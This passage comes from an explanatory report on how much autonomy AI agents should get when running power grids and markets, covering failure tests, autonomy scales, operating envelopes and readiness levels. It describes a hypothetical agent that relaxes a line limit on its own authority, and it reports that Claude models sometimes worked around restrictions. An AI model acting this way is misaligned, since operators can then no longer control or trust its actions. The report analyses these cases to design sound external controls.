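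With a tail this heavy, large blackouts account for about as much lost power as medium ones, despite being rare. If harm grows faster than lost power, as it probably does when hospitals and water pumps run out of backup supply, large blackouts cause more total harm than medium ones. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) concludes that the risk from large blackouts exceeds the risk from medium ones in the western grid. It also finds that the average blackout size varies greatly from year to year. A few years of small blackouts are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

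The agent's job is to remove small overloads, but some ways of preventing small blackouts could ultimately increase the risk of large ones, according to *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007). The paper argues that slow pressures keep pushing grids toward a critical point: demand grows, owners want to use their lines fully, and engineers upgrade the system in response to blackouts. Preventing small blackouts changes that balance, probably because it removes the prompt for upgrades. Demand then keeps growing until there is no spare capacity left to absorb a failure.

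Newman, Carreras and colleagues examined this mitigation paradox in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* by simulating a grid that expands over time. Preventive measures could make blackouts of every size less frequent while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. In some cases, measures against small blackouts backfired. The evidence comes from simulation, and a real operator can plan upgrades before blackouts occur, so the paradox is a warning of what could happen, without an estimate of its likelihood. Still, the invented operator's managers might plausibly postpone a new line because the agent is coping so well.

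They could check for this by charting the average load on the lines alongside the number of overloads. If overloads fall and loading stays the same, the agent has made the grid safer. If overloads fall while loading climbs year after year, the operator is using the gain to run the lines closer to their limits, and λ is probably rising.

### The same calculation for markets

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied similar mathematics to price changes. They used a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Its *branching ratio*, n, is the average number of further price changes that one change triggers directly. By the same series as before, a price change caused by outside news leads to an average of n/(1 − n) more. The share of all price changes that earlier ones triggered is therefore n, so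 a ratio of 0.7 means that earlier changes triggered 70% of them.

They fitted the model to trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The ratio was about 0.3 in 1998 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 on, and it reached 0.95 in the flash crash of May 2010. The rise coincided with the spread of algorithmic trading. If the estimate is right, automation made this market much more tightly coupled in about ten years without anyone deciding that it should.

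*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) reports a very different result for the same market. Their ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of a price change fades quickly and fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, while Hardiman and colleagues let the influence fade slowly and used two-month periods.

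To test whether the earlier method could have created the trend, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial price changes with a ratio of exactly 1 throughout, but with reactions that got faster over the years, as they had in the real market. The earlier method gave ratios below 1 that rose steadily, because more of each change's influence fell inside the 30-minute window as reactions sped up. They agree that short-term feedback increased, so the dispute is about total feedback. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) accepts that the fast-fading assumption biased the earlier estimates.

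Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that a ratio near 1 can itself come from the way analysts fit the model. Later work gives them a good deal of support:

- If news arrives faster at some times than others, a model that misses this will treat the busy spells as feedback. In *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017), a more flexible treatment of the news rate cut the estimate for one trading session from 0.89 to 0.54.
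- A short runaway episode can dominate the result. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) describes artificial data with a ratio of 0.65 apart from one such episode. The true average over time was 0.79, and the typical estimate was 0.96.
- The data feed can create events. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, found that the combined US price feed often records one price move as two, because updates from different exchanges arrive a fraction of a millisecond apart. In the stocks studied, this roughly tripled the apparent feedback within one second.

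*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats a fitted ratio of exactly 1 as a sign of a fault in the model or the data, but researchers still report values near 1. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds an electricity market close to critical in both normal and stressed conditions. The ratio differs by only 0.0025 between the two, so it would give poor warning of stress.

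Given this dispute, a regulator shouldn't set a rule such as "trading AI may operate while n is below 0.8". The ratio counts price changes, most of which are harmless, so 0.8 in a market doesn't mean what it would mean for line failures. It is more useful for comparing a market before and after AI systems gain authority to trade. Lee recommends reporting only the feedback within a fixed window of one or ten seconds, because the data determine this more firmly than the total. An exchange could measure this short-term feedback the same way in both periods. It would need many days of data from each period, since the figure varies considerably from day to day.

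### Whether people have time to react

Neither λ nor n measures how fast a cascade spreads. A cascade with a λ of 0.7 may take six hours or one minute, and a dispatcher has time to step in only in the slower case.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely. The final report of a 49-member expert panel (ENTSO-E, 2026) attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, sudden drops in output and the disconnection of generators in Spain. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the first generators disconnected at 12:32 and the cascade took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

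Ren and Dobson allow operators up to an hour to finish responding to an outage. In Spain and Portugal, the whole system collapsed in 90 seconds. A dispatcher who noticed the first disconnection immediately would hardly have had time to identify the power station. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) lists delayed responses among the factors, but once the cascade had started, only automatic equipment could have acted quickly enough.

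For each kind of mistake the agent might make, the operator can compare the time until the next failure with the time people need to notice, understand and correct the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm takes 1 minute, a diagnosis 5 and a correction 4, for a total of 10 minutes. A slightly overloaded line heats up slowly and may last 20 minutes, so the dispatcher can have time to correct the mistake. Voltage can get out of control in seconds, which is too fast for the dispatcher to intervene, even if the agent's approval document lists human oversight as a safeguard. Switching lines affects both voltage and power flow, so the hypothetical agent could cause both problems with the same action.

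The blackout also showed a limit of outage records. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another while voltage rose. Earlier data on line outages in the region therefore could not have been used to estimate λ for that kind of cascade.

### Scores for AI-run infrastructure

*AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (Nogay, 2026) proposes a single score for how tightly an AI system is coupled to its surroundings. This Infrastructure Coupling Coefficient multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: how far the AI has penetrated energy infrastructure, how much it depends on data infrastructure, and how embedded it is in physical systems. A separate Autonomy Index averages four more, including the share of decisions that nobody overrides.

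Nobody can yet measure the coupling score. Nogay gives smart grids 0.75, finance 0.50 and manufacturing 0.80, but describes the values as illustrative and conceptual. The formula also doesn't measure how far failures spread. Finance scores low because it has little physical equipment, although a bad order can affect a whole market in less than a second. A grid with half-loaded lines would get the same score as a grid at its limits if both used AI in the same way. These choices may be sensible for the proposal's purpose, which is to judge whether AI is becoming a technology as fundamental as electricity, but they don't help someone decide whether to let an agent open a breaker.

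### Assuming that the action goes wrong

Grid engineers already have a test for automatic actions that doesn't require a score or an estimate of how often the equipment errs. North American grids contain *remedial action schemes*, which detect specified conditions and respond with a preset action, such as disconnecting a generator or rearranging the network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets out how owners must justify these schemes in its reliability standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023).

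In the central test, engineers consider two failures that a single faulty component could cause. If the scheme fails to act when it should, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require for the event in question. If the scheme acts when it should not, the grid must remain stable, no cascade may occur, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits. The standard's terms for the two qualities are *dependability* (acting when needed) and *security* (not acting otherwise). Improving one can harm the other. For example, a backup that can trigger the action alone improves dependability but adds another way for the scheme to act by mistake.

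The test suits AI unusually well because it starts from the wrong action, whatever the reason for it. An engineer can calculate what would happen if a language model opened a breaker, even without understanding how the model made that choice.

Here is the test applied to the invented agent, with illustrative figures. Lines A, B and C can each carry 1,000 MW continuously and 1,150 MW for 20 minutes. Line A is carrying 1,050 MW, B 700 MW and C 900 MW. Opening the breaker would move 200 MW off line A, 150 MW of it to B and 50 MW to C. On maintenance days, B can carry only 800 MW, even briefly.

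| Action | If the agent fails to act | If the agent acts wrongly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker on a normal day | A stays at 1,050 MW, and dispatchers have 20 minutes to fix a problem that takes them 10 | B rises to 850 MW and C to 950, both within their limits | Passes |
| Open the breaker on a maintenance day | The same | B rises to 850 MW, exceeds its limit and disconnects, and its power pushes A and C far beyond theirs | Fails |
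| Change a generator's output by up to 50 MW | The same | A change in the wrong direction raises A to 1,100 MW at most, and dispatchers still have time | Passes |

The results in the table do not depend on the agent's accuracy. Even if the agent read the maintenance schedule correctly 999 times in 1,000, opening the breaker on a maintenance day would fail the test, because the grid could not withstand the one error. The operator could leave that action to the dispatchers, or have a separate device block it whenever B's limit is lowered. A full study would also check voltages, which the table omits.

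NERC's engineers wrote the standard for schemes with a short list of fixed actions, and several parts of it don't fit an agent well. The standard covers a single faulty component, but an agent with an outdated limit may act wrongly when no component is faulty. The operator should therefore assume that the wrong action occurs, whatever its source. According to the standard's guidance, the worst case often occurs when a scheme takes all its programmed actions at once. For the agent, that would mean every action it is allowed to take. With 60 permitted switching actions and 200 representative states of the grid, again illustrative figures, testing each action takes 12,000 calculations and testing each pair takes another 354,000. A computer can do that many, but it can't test every sequence that an agent with free choice of actions might invent, which is a strong argument for giving the agent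 a fixed list.

The deadlines would need to change too. Each time a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, its owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. An agent that acted 40 times a day could take 4,800 actions before the analysis of its first one was due. The standard also requires a new evaluation at least every five years, because growing demand or new lines can make a harmless action dangerous. Any change to a scheme's logic, other than correcting errors, must be reviewed before it goes into service. By that rule, replacing the agent's language model would count as a functional modification and need a review, however similar the two models seemed in use.

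The standard has lighter requirements for *limited impact* schemes, which can't cause or contribute to a cascade or to instability, whether they act by mistake or fail to act. Only the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the wider grid, can put a new scheme in this category; its owner can't. In the example, small changes to generator output might qualify, but opening the breaker would not. An operator could first hand over actions that meet this definition in every state of the grid in which the agent may act.

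## Setting what the AI may do without asking

Once engineers know which actions the grid could survive if the agent got them wrong, somebody has to write down which of those the agent may take without asking. The grid's tolerance for error limits how broad a permission can be. The agent's accuracy only helps to decide whether the permission is worth granting.

### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil grades each AI agent's capability from C1 to C5 and, separately, its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. The capability grade limits how much autonomy the agent can have. Reviewers then decide how far below that limit it should work, based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse its actions and who will answer for them.

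ExxonMobil holds two agents already in use one step below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan a whole repair from a general request, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair could corrupt data that other programs use. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a mistake in equipment size can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. The data agent has more freedom largely because people can check and reverse its work.

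The ceiling itself suits infrastructure less well. It lets a system that recognises patterns but can't plan run only when a person calls it. That would rule out protective relays, which can't plan either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that helps run online services, avoids this problem. It grades authority by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. A simple controller with one pre-approved repair therefore has more authority than a system that is brilliant at investigating but can only read data.

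People also use "autonomy" to mean both what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a capability. When a vendor calls an agent highly autonomous, the vendor may be reporting a test result, but a manager may take it as a recommendation about permissions.

### What "level 3" permits

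The best-known autonomy scale is for driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, has six levels:

- **Level 0:** The person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** The system steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** The system does both while the driver watches the road.
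- **Level 3:** The system does all the driving in specified conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** The system also brings the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, but still works only in specified conditions.
- **Level 5:** The system can drive wherever a person could.

A J3016 level describes how driving is divided between the person and the system. It doesn't certify that the arrangement is safe, and it shows little about how much the system may do. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace can be Level 4, while a car that drives itself on motorways may be only Level 3. The specified conditions, which correspond to an operating envelope, are often more informative than the level.

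The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels. At Level 0, AI processes information in the background with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act while a person oversees it, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's March 2024 guidance divides Level 3 into 3A, where a person monitors remotely, and 3B, where nobody does.

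EASA released the latest text, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and was open for comment until 12 August, according to EASA's announcement. mefby's unsigned essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two kinds of oversight that the draft proposes for this level. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, while in delegated oversight a separate system does the monitoring. None of this is binding yet. Bailey (2026) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the formal rule proposal of November 2025 is meant to prepare for requirements on assistance and human-AI teaming.

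EASA also limits AI according to how serious a failure would be. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA would not at first accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, even at Levels 1 and 2. The grid operator needs a similar second limit, because advice about a critical action can do great harm if tired dispatchers approve everything.

Several proposals from 2026 adapt such scales to AI agents. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* has four stages, from assistance to "governed autonomy", and moves an agent through them as it demonstrates reliability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* sets an agent's autonomy separately from its permission to take part in an action, so an agent may be allowed to help with a payment but not to complete it alone. The scales number their steps differently, as the table shows.

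| Scale | What level 3 permits | First level at which the system may act without approval of each action |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International, driving | Doing all the driving, with a person ready to take over | 1 |
| EASA, aviation | Operating with little or no human intervention | 2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, company AI | Carrying out multi-step tasks under supervision | 3, if people can reverse the action or limit its harm |
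| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Acting alone within set limits | 3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, online services | Carrying out an action that a person has approved | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, energy | Proposing which constraints to relax, without carrying anything out | 4 |

A vendor who calls an agent "level 3" could mean that it never acts alone or that it hardly ever needs a person. A reviewer can ignore the number and ask what the agent can change before a person checks its work.

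### A-CPES: levels for an energy system

The A-CPES framework from Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed of these proposals for a grid, but it is a design with no field results. Its autonomy level is a setting, like the threshold on a protective relay, and engineers must revalidate it whenever the agent's memory or tools change. Each level adds to what the operator has authorised the agent to do.

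| Level | What the operator authorises | Evidence for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A0, no adoption | Nothing | None |
| A1, read-only | Which data the agent may search | Complete labels show where information came from, and staff can replay what the agent did |
| A2, advisory | Also which kinds of problem it may work on | Staff can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also which constraints it may propose to relax | In rare conditions, its choices reflect how much each constraint matters physically |
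| A4, bounded loop | Also limits on the whole sequence of actions, and a quota of commitments to other parties | Every step stays within limits, and no commitments conflict |
| A5, supervised autonomy | All of the above | Records of drills in which staff took over in rare conditions |

The invented agent is at A2, and its managers want A4 for some actions. Under the framework, a year of trouble-free running would not justify this, because evidence for promotion has to come from rare conditions. The evidence for A4 would also reveal the switching plan that ends safely but breaks a limit on the way. At A4 and A5, keeping permission also depends on regular takeover drills.

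The schedule doesn't specify how many rare events are enough. A5 appears to authorise nothing that A4 doesn't, so the difference must lie in supervision, which the paper barely describes. The paper also doesn't make clear whether each row's evidence is for entering that level or leaving it. Entering seems more likely, because A5 has a row and no level above it. But then an agent has to show that its sequences of actions comply before it has authority to carry them out, so the operator would need to test them through shadow running or simulation.

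The second setting is where the control loop closes, meaning where the agent's output takes effect with no person in between. There are five possible places:

| Closing place | Where the output takes effect | What people do | Time available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-I, observation | Nowhere outside the agent | Read it if they wish | Any | Monitoring |
| M-II, advisory | In the dispatch organisation | Review every result | Hours to days | Planning the next day's generation |
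| M-III, approval | In the models that staff use for planning | Check at set stages | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling generation during the day |
| M-IV, envelope | In physical equipment | Set limits and respond when the system leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, battery scheduling |
| M-V, negotiation | In agreements with other parties | Audit afterwards | The payment cycle | Selling the output of many small generators together |

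An operator chooses between them by considering how much information from different parts of the system a decision needs, how hard an error would be to undo, and how long people have to react. Zhang and colleagues consider rescheduling generation every 15 minutes. Advisory closure is too slow because a dispatcher would have to understand and act on every result within the cycle. Envelope closure gives the AI too much freedom because sometimes no schedule satisfies every constraint, and someone with the right authority has to decide which constraint to give up. They therefore choose approval closure. By the same reasoning, small generator changes by the invented agent could close at M-IV, while switching should stay at M-III or M-II.

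### Relaxing a constraint as an exercise of authority

The framework's most important argument rests on the choice of which constraint to give up. A conventional learned controller picks actions from a fixed list and must respect fixed limits, so a checker with the same limits will detect any violation. An agent, by contrast, formulates the problem itself, including which constraint to give up.

Suppose line A's limit is 1,000 MW and no permitted action can bring its load below 1,020 MW. The agent changes the limit to 1,050 MW, finds a plan, and passes both the plan and the revised problem to a checker, which reports that the plan meets every limit. The arithmetic is right, but the agent has decided that line A may run overloaded, and on a grid that decision belongs to a particular office. Dispatchers sometimes run a line above its continuous limit for a few minutes, and they may be right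 to, but they have the authority to do so and are accountable for the result.

This argument holds however good the agent's judgement is, because nobody gave the agent permission to choose 1,050 MW, even if it was a sensible figure. Zhang and colleagues propose that the operator list in advance which constraints the agent may relax, and that a separate safety check examine both the problem the agent has set up and the action it proposes. In the example, the checker would stop on finding that the agent's limit for line A differs from the operator's.

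### Can the operator hand over only part of the job?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's work can't usefully be divided. They list seven parts: interpreting a goal, gathering information, formulating the problem, running the tools, carrying out the plan, delegating to others and remembering what worked. They contend that if one is missing, the rest lose their value. An agent that can't gather information, for example, is a script that runs a solver on old study cases. If it can't carry out a plan, people still have to work out the safe order of switching.

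The argument identifies real losses, but a less useful agent isn't a useless one. Evidence from online services suggests that partial handover has some value:

- Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise and six only investigate. Several of the advisory systems are in real use, which shows that staff find a use for them, though not that they improve results.
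- An agent that followed written procedures located faults with 64% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for one that chose its own steps. Here, restricting the agent made it better.
- Narya, an older system that predicts failures and takes a few preventive steps, has 15 months of measured results in production. Zhao and colleagues consider its evidence strong because its list of actions is so short.

Narya isn't a language-model agent, and none of these systems runs a grid, where a bad action is usually harder to undo than on a server. The comparisons also didn't measure how much value a partial agent loses relative to a complete one. Still, the results come from working systems or controlled tests, and the case for indivisibility has no evidence of either kind.

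The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues keep all seven parts running even when the agent may only advise. They object to removing parts of the agent's work, but they accept that people can approve each result. An operator can therefore follow the framework and grant authority one action at a time. The operator can probably also leave out delegation and long-term memory at first, because the framework traces failures to them: agents that promise the same reserve power twice, and habits that build up in memory without anyone approving them.

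### Google's cooling systems: advice first, then control

Google made the same change from advice to control in cooling its data centres. In 2016 its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other cooling equipment, and reported that it could cut cooling energy use by 40%. Operators found the recommendations useful but said carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), DeepMind announced that the AI now controlled the equipment directly.

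Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different combinations of settings and chose the one that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. It discarded actions when its confidence was low. The rest had to pass two sets of checks, one against limits the operators had written and the other in the data centre's own control system. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

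Savings rose from about 12% at launch to around 30% some months later. DeepMind then used the approach in buildings run by others. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites.

The DeepMind case supports starting with advice and then handing over a narrow set of actions. It is weaker evidence that this approach could work on a grid. Water and air take time to warm up, so operators can usually correct a bad setting before it does damage, and a mistake in one building doesn't spread to the next. DeepMind's figures measure energy saved, not how often operators had to take back control.

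### Knight Capital and the limits on trading programs

On 1 August 2012, a conventional trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on that server.

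The old function split customers' orders into smaller ones. It should have stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to stop the problem removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

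Knight had a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Staff had to watch a screen that showed positions but not limits, and that raised no alarm. Before trading opened, 97 automatic emails had mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The SEC's market access rule, which was already in force, requires brokers to have controls that stop orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous. A limit that was only written in a policy document or shown on a screen was not enough, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

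The EU's rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more specific. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also have a kill switch that lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This automatic shutoff would probably have stopped Knight's program early, because it works even if nobody recognises the fault.

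A kill switch prevents further orders but doesn't reverse completed trades, and Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars' worth of shares. Cutting off the grid agent would not undo its last action either, so limits that apply before the agent acts matter more than being able to stop it afterwards.

### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment. The guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that unreliable AI could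 couple actions more tightly and increase the risk of cascading failure.

The guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. In the guidance, safety means protecting people and property from physical harm. Changing a generator's output to reduce the load on a line is not obviously a safety decision if separate protection will disconnect the line in time. Allowing the line to run overloaded is much closer to one. The hypothetical agent could therefore choose among actions that other equipment has already confirmed as safe, but it should not help set the limits.

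In their voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners use the word "limit", which leaves room for some automatic control. They ask owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and regain control in time, and they would leave high-consequence decisions to people. The invented operator can turn "in time" into numbers.

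### An operating envelope for the invented agent

Here is a first envelope for the agent, with illustrative figures throughout. As before, line A can carry 1,000 MW continuously and 1,150 MW for 20 minutes, and dispatchers need 10 minutes to deal with a mistake.

| Part of the envelope | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Raise or lower the output of eight named power stations that are already running. No switching, and no starting or stopping a station |
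| Size | At most 50 MW per action |
| Rate | One action in any 15 minutes. After four actions, a dispatcher must re-enable the agent |
| Timing | Only in the first 8 minutes of an overload |
| Excluded conditions | A storm warning, any nearby line out of service or with a lowered limit, voltage outside its normal range, any line above 1,050 MW, or measurements more than a minute old |
| Reversibility | Only stations that can change their output by at least 12.5 MW a minute |
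| No permitted solution | Stop and call a dispatcher. Relax nothing |

The size and rate limits depend on each other. If line A is at 1,050 MW, one wrong change of 50 MW takes it to 1,100 MW, which it can carry for 20 minutes. A second takes it to 1,150 MW, the most it can carry even briefly, and a third would exceed that limit. An agent that acted every five minutes could make all three mistakes within the 10 minutes that a dispatcher needs to correct the first. With 15 minutes between actions, the dispatcher has time to correct one mistake before the agent can make another.

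The timing rule is easier to overlook because Line A's 20 minutes start when the overload does, which may be well before the agent acts. If the agent makes a mistake in minute 12, the dispatcher will finish correcting it in minute 22, two minutes too late. The last safe moment to act is therefore minute 10, and the envelope leaves two minutes to spare. The timing rule and the 15-minute wait together give the agent one attempt at each overload. If that attempt fails, a dispatcher takes over and still has time to solve the problem.

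Whether an action is reversible also depends on how much time there is to undo it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a programmer can undo a software change, but a command to a chemical process may be impossible to reverse. A generator can always return to its earlier output, but the dispatcher has only four of the 10 minutes to make the correction. Undoing a 50 MW change in that time requires a station that can change its output by 12.5 MW a minute. Starting or stopping a station may take hours to undo, so the envelope excludes both.

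At first, the envelope doesn't permit the agent to relax any constraints. Later, the operator might let it exceed a cost target when no cheaper solution exists, while keeping every line limit fixed. Zhang and colleagues propose a short relaxation list of this kind. Before granting any authority, the managers can check last year's proposals against the envelope and count how many would have qualified. If only two of the 40 daily proposals qualify, the saving may not justify the work, and the operator can look for ways to reduce the coupling before considering looser rules.

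The operator has to enforce these rules outside the model. Writing them into the agent's instructions would leave enforcement to the agent, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The operator should put a conventional program, called a gateway, between the agent and the grid. The gateway has the only login that can change a generator's output. It keeps its own copy of the line limits, reads the maintenance records and measurements itself, counts the agent's actions, and refuses any request that breaks a rule or that it lacks the data to check.

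*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) gives three conditions under which such a gateway can guarantee that every action was authorised. Every action the agent can take must go through the gateway, nobody may have stolen or copied the keys that prove authorisation, and the action carried out must be exactly the one the gateway checked. The design is conceptual and has no test results, but the operator can check the three conditions on its own system. The first is the most likely to fail, for example if an engineer once saved time by giving the agent a maintenance login that bypasses the gateway.

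Dai and colleagues would restrict the language model further. In their design for power grids, explicit optimisation keeps the system within its hard limits, and language models improve the interface and the explanations. In the invented example, an optimiser would choose the generator change from the permitted range, while the agent would gather the information and explain the choice. Dispatchers would get less inventive proposals, but generator changes of 50 MW don't need much inventiveness.

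The gateway's effectiveness depends on who can change its settings. Neither the agent nor the managers whose budget benefits from wider limits should have access to them. At the invented operator, the engineers who set the protective relays could also maintain the gateway, under the same rules for approving and recording changes.

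## What a readiness score does and does not show

The envelope and the gateway restrict what the agent can do, but the operator still has to judge whether all three have been tested enough to go into service. Engineers and vendors often answer with a *readiness level*, a step on one of the readiness scales. "Level 9" is simple to write into a contract or a board paper, and managers can easily take it to mean more than it does.

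### NASA's nine levels

NASA introduced its technology readiness levels in the 1970s, when researchers and mission planners had different ideas of what proved a technology ready. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the scale from a seven-step version published in 1989 to the nine-step version of 1995. The US Department of Defense has required the scale in new procurement programmes since 2001. The table summarises the software levels in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

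| Level | What the developers have done | Evidence they must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Described the basic principles | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | Identified a practical use, still speculative | A written account of its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Built a few functions to check critical predictions | Results that confirm the predictions |
| 4 | Joined the key components in a laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
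| 5 | Tested the software end to end in that environment | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | Shown a prototype working on full-scale, realistic problems | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Shown a prototype with all key functions in the real operating environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Finished, debugged and documented the final system | Test results that verify the predictions |
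| 9 | Used the system successfully in a real mission | Documented results from the mission |

A "relevant" environment is similar enough to the real one that test results are evidence of how the system would perform there. For the grid agent, that could be a simulator running on the operator's own data.

From level 3 to level 8, developers have to predict how the technology will perform and then show that it performs as predicted. An impressive result that nobody predicted doesn't raise a technology's level. The grid agent's developers might have to state in advance how many of its proposals dispatchers will reject in a week with two lines out of service. If they can't, they don't yet understand the agent well enough for it to move up, even if the week goes smoothly.

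Level 9, the top of NASA's technology readiness scale, requires only a successful mission. That is reasonable for a spacecraft, which may fly once, but an AI agent on a power grid could meet the same requirement after a single afternoon with no grid disturbances.

### A version for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. At levels 0 to 2, researchers develop an idea and try it on sample or simulated data. At levels 3 to 5, they write sturdier code, test it on real data for a possible use and hand it over to product engineers. The engineers bring the code up to product standard at level 6, connect it to existing systems at level 7, and test its final form at level 8, including by shadow running. At level 9, they deploy the system and continuously monitor the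 data and the model.

A project goes through a review before it moves from one level to the next, and the review panel gets larger as the stakes rise. At level 0, the head of the research team can approve the work alone. At level 8, the panel includes a representative for everyone with a stake in the system, and it goes through every requirement before deciding whether to deploy.

Some of the level 7 tests would suit the invented agent well. In one kind, engineers check the data for errors at different points as it moves through the system. They could lower line B's limit in the maintenance records and check that the new figure reaches the agent's plan. In another kind, they specify how the output should change when the input does. For example, if B's limit falls, the agent should never respond by sending more power to B.

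Lavin and colleagues expect projects to move backwards as well as forwards. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. In one example, a team that had deployed a system for finding defects in metal surfaces learned that moving it to a new site changed the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team went back from level 9 to level 4 to use what it had learned in the field, and added a check for this problem to its routine tests. The example shows that the method is workable, but the paper doesn't compare it with similar projects run differently, so we can't tell whether it works better than other methods.

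A whole system also gets the readiness level of its least ready part. Some engineers dislike this rule. An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues that a few untested valves at level 3 put an entire blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency, at level 3, although a quick test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5. This complaint is fair when the score is used to decide where to spend money. It is weaker when the score is used to decide how much authority to give a system, because the valves are still untested, even if testing them would be quick.

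### Scoring the connections

NASA's scale rates components, but components that work separately may fail when connected. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies, each evaluated on its own, used different units of measurement. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) therefore adds nine *integration readiness levels* for the connections between parts. At level 1, engineers have chosen a medium for the connection. At level 3, the two parts exchange data that both can interpret. Level 4 requires a way to check that the data received match the data sent, level 6 requires labelled units, and level 9 requires successful use in operation. According to the paper, many failed integrations never get past level 3 because people assume that two parts that can exchange data are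 fully integrated.

The invented agent has this kind of connection to the maintenance records. It can read them, but nothing checks that the limit it uses is current.

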